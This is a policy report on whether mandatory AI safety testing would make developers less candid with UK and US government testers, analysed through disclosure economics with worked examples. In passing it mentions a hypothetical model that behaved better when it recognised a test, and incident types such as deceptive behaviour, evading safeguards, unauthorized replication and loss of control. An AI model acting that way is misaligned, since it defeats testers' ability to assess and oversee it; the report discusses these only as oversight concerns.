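# Would mandatory AI safety testing make developers less candid with government testers?

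## What government AI testers learn today, and the argument against compulsion

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are public bodies that test AI models for dangerous abilities, often before the public can use them. Both concentrate on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and both depend on the cooperation of the companies that build them. No British or US federal law requires a developer to submit a model for testing.

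Some legislators want a mandate, meaning a legal duty to submit AI models for testing, to report findings, or both. Which of these the law requires matters a good deal. One objection is that a mandate would make developers less candid with government testers, which is a separate issue from what they hand over. Candor here means telling a tester early, without being asked, what one knows that bears on a model's risks, including bad news and doubts. A company's engineers can now mention an odd result to a government tester by phone, days after they see it. Under a legal duty, the objection goes, the same company would disclose only what the rule strictly requires, usually through its lawyers, which this report calls minimal compliance.

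People often confuse candor with access and with how hard a company looks for problems in its own models. Suppose a company is about to release a model, and its staff noticed during training that an earlier version behaved better whenever it seemed to recognize a test. Whether AISI gets the model before release is a question of access, and whether the staff mention the earlier version is a question of candor. AISI could have the model for a month without hearing about the earlier version. If nobody at the company had run the experiment that exposed the behavior, the staff could be completely frank with AISI and still have nothing to report.

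### AISI, CAISI and their agreements

AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. When the government renamed it in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Commons that the new name fitted the team's longstanding work on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons or cyber-attacks (Parallel Parliament, 2025). AISI's staff also study loss of control, in which a model escapes or resists human direction. They had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer by AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2025). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's pre-deployment evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

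CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Commerce Department agency that writes standards and does not regulate. It was also founded as an AI Safety Institute, and took its present name in June 2025. Its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, covered access to major new models before and after their public release.

Under such agreements, testers can get much more access than a paying customer. They may work with a version of the model from which the developer has removed the safeguards. An ordinary model may refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen, which leaves testers unable to tell whether it could. Testers use the version without safeguards to learn what an attacker would get after breaking them, and they separately attack the protected version to learn how hard the safeguards are to break. Testers also talk with the developer's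 staff about how the safeguards work, which tests the company has already run and where the results looked strange.

Those conversations matter most when testing time is short, as it often is. At a July 2026 hearing, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard said that AISI had only interim results, from a shortened testing period, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, he said, the institute had been unable to verify that the final configuration was effective. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the MPs more detail. Even if Narayan is right, no tester can try everything in a few weeks, so a developer's hint about where to look could save days of searching.

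An agreement gives a tester no power to compel developers. AISI relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and that goodwill has already proved fragile. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, and access returned only after 17 days. The institute also cannot delay a release. When Maynard suggested to the minister, Narayan, that Britain could not stop these models from being released, Narayan agreed and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either. Six months earlier, the government had been asked in a parliamentary question what it could do if AISI judged that a model might seriously help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In another answer under the heading *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied that the government favors regulating AI at the point of use, and pointed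 to powers in sector-specific laws.

AISI also relies on developers' cooperation to publish what it learns. Developers share unreleased models and internal details in confidence, and AISI has no statutory right to publish this information if a company objects. When Maynard questioned how thorough the tests were, Narayan referred him to the developers' own safety documents, which include AISI's evaluations.

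Supporters of voluntary testing could reasonably stress that a developer takes little risk by telling AISI about an alarming result, because AISI cannot delay the launch or fine anyone. But for the same reason, AISI can do little more than warn ministers and suggest fixes if the company decides to release anyway.

### Executive Order 14409

The American arrangements became more formal on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up two things in consultation with other departments.

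One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, which the director of the NSA uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask the government whether a model still under development will count as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners to help protect critical infrastructure.

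The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, usually before the public does. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the actual delay before public release can exceed 30 days. An earlier draft, also voluntary, had asked for up to 90 days before public release. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives had argued that the longer window would slow product releases.

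The section's final clause bars anyone from reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This keeps officials from using the order to create a licensing scheme, but it does not bind Congress, which could still pass a law. A White House official told reporters that officials had finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August and that talks on next steps were under way. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of offensive cyber capability.

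Nothing in this section of the order asks developers to share their own findings with the government. It provides for access to models, under terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, and lets the government share its assessments with developers. The closest it comes to asking for candor is the conversation about whether an unfinished model will count as covered, which could take place long before release and would be of little use if the company held back. The order leaves that decision to the NSA, includes NIST only as a body to consult, and does not mention CAISI by name. Engineers might well talk differently to an intelligence agency than to a standards institute, but the order is too recent for anyone to know.

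### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument that compulsion would cost more candor than it is worth has four premises:

1. Developers are candid with government testers now.
2. They are candid because sharing is voluntary.
3. A mandate would displace that candor.
4. The loss would exceed what the mandate gains.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. A mandate can reduce developers' candor only if they are candid today, and for reasons that a law would affect. The conclusion can also be doubtful even when each premise is plausible. Someone who gives each of the four a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, should give the whole argument about a 24 percent chance.

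The best evidence that developers are candid with government testers now would be a record of companies volunteering bad news, such as a worrying training result that a developer reported to AISI before AISI or any journalist had found it. Evidence that they are not candid would be cases in which testers learned of an incident from a newspaper, or found a flaw that the company had known about for weeks. Both kinds of evidence are hard to get, because private conversations leave little public record and both sides have an interest in speaking well of the relationship. The number of models tested doesn't measure candor, since a developer could submit every model it makes and volunteer nothing about any of them.

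Developers could volunteer information about serious safety incidents. When the Commons business committee invited four AI companies to give evidence in September 2026, one question it listed was whether firms accept mandatory reporting of such incidents (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). The committee's examples were deceptive behavior, models getting round safeguards, unauthorized replication, and signs that human control may be failing. A developer is likely to see all of these first, in training or internal use, where no government tester is watching. Tests on the finished model may never reproduce them.

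Companies may share information with government testers for reasons other than the arrangement being voluntary. AISI provides expert attackers at no charge, and the company can patch the holes they find. A company may also want a reputation for responsibility, or government contracts. Fenwick's lawyers qualify the word "voluntary" because the federal government is a significant customer for many of these systems, and Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* says that participation "comes with incentives". Or a company may share information to show that no law is necessary.

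A mandate would affect these motives differently. A company that talks to testers because they are useful, or because it wants to sell to the government, would still have reason to talk after a law passed. Only a company that shares information to ward off legislation would lose its motive. But that company's candor already depended on the threat of compulsion, so a government promise never to legislate would also remove its motive.

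A useful comparison would look at what the same company tells two bodies about the same model, and when, where one body can punish the company and the other cannot. If it told both the same things at the same time, voluntariness would look unimportant. A marked difference would support the premise, provided the two bodies were about equally competent. Otherwise the company might be talking more openly to whichever one understood the problem.

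A mandate could make developers less candid with government testers. Once a statement can become evidence in an enforcement case, the developer's lawyers want to read it before it is sent. They delay it and take out the speculation, which is often the valuable part. They tend to cut sentences like "We don't understand this yet, but you might want to check it." Staff on both sides may also come to see each other as inspector and inspected, and behave accordingly.

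How much a mandate reduces candor should depend on what it requires. A duty to submit a model for testing leaves conversations between developers and testers unregulated. A duty to report findings attaches legal consequences to what developers would tell testers, which gives lawyers a stronger reason to intervene. A power to block a release gives developers another reason for caution, because anything an engineer says might affect the launch date. The claim that compulsion reduces candor is therefore weakest for a bare duty to test, and a good deal stronger for a regime in which one body hears the developer's doubts, grades the model and decides whether it can be released.

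Other industries have moved from voluntary to compulsory reporting, and their records offer more direct evidence than anything in AI on whether compulsion reduces candor. A fall in informal reports after a mandate, with formal reports containing only what the rule requires, would support that premise. Near-identical reports filed on the last permitted day would also support it. Informal reporting that continued or grew alongside compulsory reporting would count against it.

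**Is the loss bigger than the gain?** A rough sum shows what this turns on. Let *p* be the share of important models that testers get in time under voluntary agreements. Let *T* be the value of what they learn from their own tests of a model, and *C* the value of what the developer volunteers about it. Voluntary testing then yields *p*(*T* + *C*) per model. Now take the worst case for a mandate, in which it brings in every model and destroys all candor. It yields *T*. Even so the mandate comes out ahead whenever

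*C*/*T* < (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If voluntary agreements already cover nine models in ten, the mandate is a mistake when candor is worth more than a ninth as much as the tests. If they cover half the models, candor would have to be worth more than the tests for the mandate to be a mistake.

The argument against compulsion is strongest where voluntary access already works. Narayan told the July hearing that AISI had evaluated all the core recent frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. A British mandate would add few models from those three companies, and even a modest loss of candor could outweigh that gain. The argument is weaker for developers outside the agreements, because testers have little candor from them to lose. Many of those developers, particularly Chinese companies, would also be hard to reach with a British statute.

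The sum is crude. It leaves out benefits a mandate might bring besides more models to test, such as longer testing windows or a power to act on the results. It also treats *T* and *C* as separate, although a developer's hints probably improve the tests, which would count in favor of protecting candor. Evidence on this premise would come from comparing cases where a volunteered fact changed what testers found or what the company fixed with cases where testers missed a danger because they got the model late or not at all.

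### Who argues what

Few people state the candor argument outright. The closest official sources come is the British government's defense of AISI's voluntary status, which is about access rather than candor.

In July 2025, an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Clark (2025) answered for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing expert regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems, at the point of use. Narayan went further in February 2026, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights for *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said that most British regulation checks compliance after a product is released, while AISI works closely with developers to assess models and reduce risks before release. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, reminded him that jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore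 its safeguards, had worked on every system in AISI's December 2025 report. She asked whether the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. Narayan called AISI "unparalleled globally in its access to models pre-deployment" and said he had seen no reason to redesign it to improve that access, but would keep the matter under review.

By July he had a fuller case. As far as he knew, no country, except possibly the United States, got models before release because a statute required it. He told the business committee that Britain got them anyway "as a result of capability, not statute", and that anyone who wanted to change this arrangement had to show that Britain would keep its access. He did not rule out legislation, and he called Britain's ability to see the models "very tenuous".

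This is a respectable argument for caution, but it fits poorly with the claim that developers cooperate because cooperation is voluntary. If they come to AISI because its staff are unusually good, as Narayan's phrase implies, they should still want to come after a law passes, since the staff would be just as good. A law is compatible with a capable AISI unless it damages that capability or drives developers away, and Narayan did not explain how either would happen. He also did not mention candor. A believer in the candor argument could add that AISI's skill gets it access to developers and its lack of power keeps them talking openly, which may be right.

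The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, holds that AISI should not become a regulator. That position is compatible with the candor argument, but also with mandatory testing, because Parliament could require developers to submit their models to AISI and have a different body enforce the requirement and punish breaches.

The fullest statement of the opposing view is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the Commons committee that questioned Narayan in July under a shorter name. It lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers to get models, of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee calls AISI's work invaluable, credits voluntary cooperation with making it possible, and wants to protect both. But it objects that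 cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

The committee's complaint could hold even if developers are candid today. A company might tell AISI everything for three years and then say nothing in the fourth, when the news is worst and a launch is worth the most. A mandate could plausibly get more information from developers in that situation while reducing how much they share on average. The committee is concerned with the bad case and defenders of candor with the average, so a good part of their disagreement depends on how much one fears the bad case.

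The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, came out in favor of mandatory testing in July 2026, a month after OpenAI had called for it. OpenAI's position is some evidence against the claim that compulsion would make developers less candid, since a company presumably does not expect to resent a mandate it asks for. But it does not refute the claim. A developer may favor a rule because it also binds competitors, and a policy team's support for a law does not determine what the company's engineers will feel free to tell testers on the phone once the law is in force.

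On September 4, Onwurah wrote on behalf of the House of Commons science committee to ask whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient after a recent incident. On September 23, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### Losing the models and losing the conversation

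On December 6, 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed an AI law. He told the BBC that the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and then "lost access to the frontier models". He said that no country could pass such a law alone, and that a legal duty to test models before release would be counter-productive. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) includes these remarks and a Guardian report that officials fear a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American systems. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports Reynolds as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

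This can sound like the candor argument, but it concerns a different loss. Reynolds fears that developers will not bring their models to Britain, or that AISI will no longer see them early. The candor argument assumes that AISI will still receive the models on time, with the required paperwork, and predicts that developers will say less about them.

The two fears also differ in where they apply. Reynolds's depends on Britain being a middling market for products that companies develop mostly in the United States and China. Those companies could decide that British customers are not worth the trouble, or their own government could tell them to stay away. An American law would face much less of this problem, because the leading American developers cannot easily leave America. But they could still become guarded with CAISI, so the candor argument, if sound, applies in both countries.

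A loss of candor would be much harder for testers to notice than a loss of access. AISI knew when it stopped receiving models in September. No British law had prompted this, which shows that voluntary access can fail for reasons unrelated to compulsion. If developers became less candid, a tester would still receive a complete and accurate form and run the usual tests, but it couldn't tell that two years earlier someone at the developer would also have called with more information.

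A refusal to share models and a loss of candor need different remedies. According to Constantin, Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That is a serious answer to a threat to withhold models, though its force depends on how much developers want British customers. Parliament could make submitting a model a condition of sale and check whether the model had arrived. It could not check in the same way whether an engineer had mentioned a doubt, so a law meant to preserve candor would have to address what happens to people and companies after they speak.

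## What economic theory predicts about testing and telling

Since around 1980, economists have studied what happens to a company after it discloses information, mostly with ordinary products in mind. In their models, a firm knows something, or could find it out, and an outsider would like to know it. A developer with a worrying test result is in much the same position as a drug maker with one, so the reasoning carries over to AI fairly well. The models are most useful for identifying the conditions under which a firm discloses what it knows. Their main weakness is that every firm in them cares only about profit. They leave out goodwill, and also resentment of orders, which experimenters have studied instead.

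### Why silence can give a firm away

The earliest result is also the most optimistic. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller who knows how good its product is, can prove any true statement about it for free, and can keep quiet but can't lie. In one example, the seller has a box that might hold anywhere from zero to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, a buyer who hears "at least six" concludes that the box holds exactly six.

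The firm with the best news discloses it to set itself apart. The second-best firm then looks worse than it is, so it discloses too, and so on down to the firm with nothing good to say. Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for what he called games of persuasion, such as one between a regulated firm and its regulator. If disclosing is no burden to the firm and the regulator can detect that something has been left out, the regulator should assume that the missing part is very bad, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything.

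If AI testing worked like this, nobody would need a reporting law, because AISI could treat silence as bad news and developers would come forward on their own. But the result depends on strong assumptions. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight, including that quality runs along a single scale, that the firm fully knows its own quality, that disclosure costs nothing, and that the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. The first three don't hold for a frontier model, because it has many kinds of risk, its developer understands some of them poorly, and explaining an odd result takes staff time and may reveal trade secrets.

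Two of the failures that Dranove and Jin describe seem especially likely in AI. Even cigarette makers with less harmful brands avoided disclosing the long-term harm of smoking, because the news would have hurt demand for all cigarettes. A developer that found a flaw in a training method its rivals also use might stay quiet for the same reason. A firm with good results today may also withhold them because it fears having to disclose worse ones later, when its silence would be conspicuous.

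### How ignorance shelters the worst news

The assumption that matters most for government testers is that the outsider knows the firm has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the firm's share price without changing its future earnings. The explanation economists now associate with the paper is that some managers have no information, and outsiders can't tell them from managers who are hiding it. In *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), some sellers are likewise informed and others not, and disclosure is again partial.

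Some simple numbers show how much room this gives. Suppose the danger in a developer's AI model could be anything from 0 to 100, each value equally likely, and a share *u* of developers haven't looked. Developers want the tester to think the danger is low. One that knows its number will disclose it only if the number is lower than what the tester would assume from silence. The cutoff *t* therefore has to equal the average danger among the silent, who are a mixture of developers that never looked (average danger 50) and developers that looked and found something worse than *t*. Solving for the cutoff gives

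*t* = 100 / (1 + √*u*).

If half the developers haven't looked, those with a danger above about 59 keep quiet. If only one in ten hasn't looked, the cutoff is about 76. Even if 99 in 100 have looked, those with the worst 9 percent of results keep quiet, and the tester can't tell them apart from the developers who haven't looked. A few developers who really don't know their danger therefore allow quite a few others to hide the results a tester would most like to hear.

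A developer that really hasn't looked for risks would like to prove it, since the tester now suspects it of hiding something. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that a private auditor couldn't certify this, because the auditor has no way to discover what the firm knows. They point out that the state is better placed, since it can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas. AISI can do neither, but it can ask a developer directly whether it ran a particular experiment. That at least replaces silence with an answer that might later prove false.

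### What survives in an informal conversation

Grossman and Milgrom were writing about statements that the listener can check, which doesn't cover an engineer telling AISI that the hacking results "looked a bit off." *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory by whether statements can be checked. One branch studies verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold information but not lie. The other studies unverifiable statements and goes back to Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

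In Crawford and Sobel's model, a better-informed sender says something to a receiver, whose response affects them both. The sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and the number of ranges depends on how far the two sides' interests differ.

In the textbook version of the model, the danger again lies between 0 and 100. The tester wants precautions that match the danger, and the developer wants them 10 points lower. If the tester took the developer's exact figure at face value, the developer would understate the danger by 10, and the tester, knowing this, would stop believing exact figures. But the developer can still credibly say whether the danger is above or below 70. The tester then sets precautions at 85 or 35, the middle of each range. A developer with a danger of 80 wants precautions of 70. Precautions of 85 would be 15 points too strict for it, but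 35 would be 35 points too lax, so it tells the truth.

With a gap of 5 points instead of 10, the tester can distinguish three ranges from the conversation, and with a gap of 1 point, seven. At 25 points or more there is only one range, so the tester learns nothing from talking.

This is the best theoretical support for the claim that compulsion reduces candor. Today a developer may want much the same fixes that AISI suggests. If AISI could delay a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the developer would want a very different response from the one AISI would choose. AISI would then lose information even if the developer's engineers only became vaguer and never lied.

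The model is about what the tester does with the information, though, and has no term for whether a law required the meeting. A mandate that obliges developers to hand over their AI models without giving the tester more power wouldn't widen the gap. A voluntary arrangement could widen it if, for example, government customers began refusing to buy any AI model that CAISI had doubts about. Developers would then have reason to be vaguer with CAISI, even though no law had changed.

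Tests themselves can also be vague. *Test Design*, a study of sellers who choose which test their product takes, concludes that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate such markets. A developer that picks its own evaluations can truthfully report that its model stayed below a danger threshold without telling testers how close it came.

### Paying to find out

Developers decide how much to investigate, and a law that changes what they must disclose also changes how much they want to find out. Most of the reasoning above treats what the firm knows as fixed. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a duty to disclose can lead sellers to test less. Their model, as Polinsky and Shavell describe it, assumes that testing costs nothing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose everything it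 found.

Polinsky and Shavell worked out the effect for firms that have to pay for the information. Each firm sells a product that may harm its buyers, and it can pay to learn how much harm to expect. Learning this costs some firms less than others. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm announces good news and keeps quiet about bad news. Under mandatory disclosure, it has to announce whatever it learns. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes tell whether a firm has the information.

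They found that firms gain more from information when disclosure is voluntary, for two reasons. The obvious one is that a firm can withhold bad news. The other, probably more interesting for AI, is that buyers suspect a silent firm of hiding something, so a firm loses more by not knowing. When a duty to disclose is enforced, buyers take silence as a sign that the firm doesn't know, and they assume only average harm. With the numbers used earlier, if half the developers haven't looked, the tester would estimate the danger behind a silence at 59 when disclosure is voluntary and at 50 when the law reliably compels it.

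A disclosure mandate can leave society better or worse off, and Polinsky and Shavell say they couldn't find a simple condition for when it helps. A mandate makes firms that have tested reveal more, but more firms test when disclosure is voluntary. The extra testing can matter because firms often test too little. If demand is linear, a firm under a duty to disclose gains exactly half of what society gains from the information, since its customers get the rest.

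Opponents of an AI mandate can fairly cite this result to argue that a duty to report can reduce testing, but the model contradicts the claim that developers volunteer bad news today. In the model, the whole social advantage of voluntary disclosure comes from extra good news. More firms test, some of them learn that their product is safer than average, and buyers who would have stayed away buy it. A government tester has little use for reassuring results and wants to hear about the alarming ones, which no firm in the model volunteers. Polinsky and Shavell also considered products that customers can use more or less carefully, which gives firms an extra reason to share what they know, and still expected firms to hide sufficiently bad news.

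Some of the lost tests may also have been wasteful. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that society does better to require disclosure from sellers. He distinguished information that only helps someone strike a better bargain from information that makes the thing being sold more valuable. Much of what developers learn from safety tests is surely of the second kind, since they can fix the problems they find, but the results of a benchmark run for a press release are closer to the first.

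Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry about AI developers in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, which covers AI models that developers use for sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data. They warn that pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely, in case they find something unflattering that they then have to disclose. They take the point from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and present it as a risk, without data on whether any developer has behaved this way.

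Charnock and colleagues still favor disclosure. They suggest that outside reviewers keep their findings confidential, which would spare the developer public embarrassment and might make it less averse to scrutiny. They concede that confidentiality can't stop a regulator from finding the developer's practices inadequate, and that an outsider without access to the AI models will struggle to check a report's claims. In their view, developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record can be used against them later. That seems a little optimistic about developers that don't know what a test would show, because a developer that never ran the test has written nothing false.

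### When owning up pays

A firm that already has bad news faces a simpler choice. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied people who have done something harmful and can either report themselves or hope that nobody finds out. Someone who reports pays a certain, smaller penalty. Someone who stays quiet pays a larger one if the authorities catch them. In the model, people report when

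cost of reporting ≤ chance of detection × penalty if caught.

If the chance of detection is one in four and the penalty is 40, a firm that has broken the rules will report itself as long as the penalty for doing so is no more than 10. Setting the reduced penalty at 10 preserves deterrence, because an offender expects to pay 10 either way. The government also saves money because it doesn't have to investigate offenders who report themselves. The less likely detection is, the larger the discount for reporting has to be. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real laws often offer too small a discount to people who would probably have escaped detection.

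They assumed that people report because they fear worse treatment if they don't. In Britain today, no law requires a developer to tell AISI about a worrying result, so the penalty for hiding one is mostly embarrassment and damaged relations, and may be quite small. If it is, developers would report only what does them almost no harm. They could still have many friendly conversations with AISI, because AISI can't do much to them.

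Penalties for hiding bad news can also make silence reassuring. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modeled firms that risk lawsuits for failing to disclose bad news, and found that this risk crowds out disclosures of good news. When hiding bad news is risky, investors take a firm's silence as a good sign, so the firm has less need to disclose good news. But they also found that stricter law can be an efficient way to get more information to investors. A strict reporting law might similarly lead developers to volunteer less good news to testers, yet leave testers better informed overall.

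Developers and testers deal with each other repeatedly rather than once. In 1984, the political scientist John Scholz modeled regulation as a repeated game. In a single encounter, the firm does best by evading the rules and the agency by enforcing them to the letter, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Over many encounters, the agency can be lenient with a firm that cooperates and crack down when it catches the firm cheating. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite built on this in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their regulator starts with persuasion and can escalate to warnings, fines and eventually the loss of a license. They expected persuasion to work better when the firm knows the regulator can escalate.

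A rough calculation suggests that goodwill alone can lead a developer to share mildly bad news but may not be enough for the most serious results. Suppose good relations with AISI are worth 2 a year to a developer, which values each year's benefit at nine-tenths of the previous year's. The relationship from next year onward is then worth 18. If AISI would discover a concealment half the time, and would then end the relationship, the expected loss from hiding something is 9. The developer will share news if it would lose less than 9 by doing so, and hide the news if it would lose more. Sharing a result that threatens a major launch could easily lose it more than 9, and this is the case that concerns the Commons business committee. A reserve penalty for concealment would raise the threshold.

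### A worked example

An example shows how the incentives to test and to tell interact. A developer is considering an extra test of a new AI model. The test costs 1 and has a 0.2 chance of finding a danger. Knowing about the danger is worth 8 to the developer, for example by letting it patch the model before a customer gets hurt. The law requires the developer to report what it finds, and a report brings a delay that costs 10. If the developer hides the finding, the government catches it half the time, and the developer then loses a total of *F* from the fine, the delay and the bad press.

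The developer's expected gain from each choice is as follows. The last column shows what happens if a report costs it only 2.

| Choice | Reporting costs 10 | Reporting costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 0 | 0 |
| Test and hide | 0.6 − 0.1*F* | 0.6 − 0.1*F* |
| Test and report | −1.4 | 0.2 |

In the middle column, a developer that tests and reports pays 1 for the test, and one time in five it gains 8 and loses 10, for an average loss of 1.4. A developer that tests and hides what it finds gets an average of 0.2 × (8 − *F*/2) − 1, or 0.6 − 0.1*F*. This is positive when *F* is below 6, so the developer tests and hides. When *F* is above 6, it doesn't test.

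Here no penalty, however large, gets the developer to run the test and report the result, though the law's drafters presumably expected a bigger penalty to produce more reports. Raising *F* from 5 to 7 makes things worse, because a developer that was quietly finding and patching the danger now leaves it in the product.

The government might not notice that the developer had stopped testing deliberately, because an engineer could still come across the danger by accident during ordinary work. By Kaplow and Shavell's rule, the developer will report an accidental discovery if 10 is no more than half of *F*, which means *F* must be at least 20. An official who counted reports would see the number rise once *F* reached 20 and conclude that the heavy penalty was working.

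If the cost of reporting falls to 2, perhaps through a promise of a quick joint fix instead of a long delay, testing and reporting brings in 0.2 on average, which is better than not testing. Hiding brings in 0.6 − 0.1*F*, so reporting is also better than hiding once *F* exceeds 4. Above that level, the developer tests and reports however high the penalty for concealment goes, whereas in the other case a severe penalty put an end to testing.

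A test that costs 1 and finds a danger one time in five has to yield 5 per finding to break even. Knowing about the danger is worth 8, so the developer can lose up to 3 per finding and still break even. It will run the test if either reporting or hiding the danger costs less than 3, and it will then choose whichever costs less. A penalty for concealment raises only the cost of hiding. If the penalty pushes that cost above 3 and reporting also costs more than 3, the developer will not run the test.

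The test in the example is marginal, meaning that the developer was only just willing to pay for it. If knowing about the danger were worth 20 to the developer instead of 8, it would run the test even with reporting at 10, and it would report what it found once *F* passed 20. Developers have strong commercial reasons to look for flaws that would embarrass them in front of customers, so a reporting law is unlikely to stop them from looking. The tests at risk are the speculative ones, where the danger falls mainly on other people or may turn out not to exist. A good share of the research on deception and loss of control is of this kind.

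### What changes when the government runs its own tests

So far, a developer that doesn't test gets zero because nobody else tests the model either, but AISI and CAISI exist to do such testing. Suppose a government tester examines the same AI model and, if the danger is there, finds it eight times in ten. Suppose it does so shortly before launch, so the developer loses the full 10 from delay and gains none of the 8 that earlier knowledge would have brought. A developer that doesn't test now loses 0.2 × 0.8 × 10, or 1.6, on average. One that tests and reports still loses 1.4, so testing and reporting is now the better choice.

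Hiding also gets riskier. If the tester's discovery also exposes the concealment, the developer loses an average of 0.8*F* per finding by hiding, compared with 10 by reporting, so it tests and reports once *F* exceeds 12.5. *F* includes the delay of 10, so the extra punishment for concealment only has to be a little over 2.5. A good enough tester would make a harsh reporting law largely unnecessary.

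But the tester has to be good. If it found the danger less than 70% of the time, the developer would lose less by not testing than by testing and reporting. AISI's shortened testing periods also matter because a developer that expects a rushed examination has less reason to look for dangers first.

A helpful tester can have the opposite effect. Suppose AISI finds the danger early and tells the developer at once, so the developer gets the full 8 from knowing. An unprepared developer then loses only 2 from each discovery and saves the price of the test. It would do better to leave the testing to AISI, so free expert testing might displace some of the developer's own effort. To avoid this, a danger that AISI finds has to leave the developer noticeably worse off than one the developer reports.

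The government could also order developers to run particular tests. Polinsky and Shavell observe that if it could perfectly control how much firms find out, it should also make them disclose the results. In practice, regulators know too little to have that control. When Polinsky and Shavell wrote, American rules required bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke. A list of compulsory AI tests would have similar gaps and would probably go out of date sooner.

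None of this requires government access to be compulsory. AISI's voluntary tests already make it riskier for developers to stay ignorant about their models. A mandate would strengthen developers' incentive to learn about them only if it covered more AI models, gave testers more time with them or let testers see more.

### The four premises in the light of theory

The models mostly suggest that developers are partly candid now. Grossman and Milgrom predict full disclosure, but under conditions that AI testing doesn't meet. In Dye's model and in Polinsky and Shavell's, developers share good and middling news and withhold the worst. In Crawford and Sobel's, they are honest but only in broad terms. If that is right, a record of what developers have volunteered should contain many minor problems and few that threatened a launch. A single well-documented case of a developer volunteering a result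 that then caused it months of delay would count against the models.

These models do not support the premise that developers are candid *because* sharing is voluntary. In each model, firms disclose because of the consequences of disclosing or staying silent. Depending on the model, what matters is a suspicious audience, a shared interest in the response or, in Kaplow and Shavell, Scholz, and Ayres and Braithwaite, the prospect of something worse. Firms do lose little by disclosing under voluntary testing, which may be what its defenders have in mind, but a legislature could also keep that loss small, as the example with a reporting cost of 2 shows.

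How mandatory testing affects candor depends on the mandate's design. Sobel and Crawford's model implies that developers would be vaguer with a tester that could block a release. Kaplow and Shavell's model implies that they would report more if the law punished concealment and was lenient with those who came forward. Both can happen at once, with developers filing more formal reports but telling testers less that is useful in conversation. Matthews and Postlewaite, and Polinsky and Shavell, identify a loss separate from reduced candor. Under a duty to report, a developer can stop looking for problems and so have less to report, even if it complies fully.

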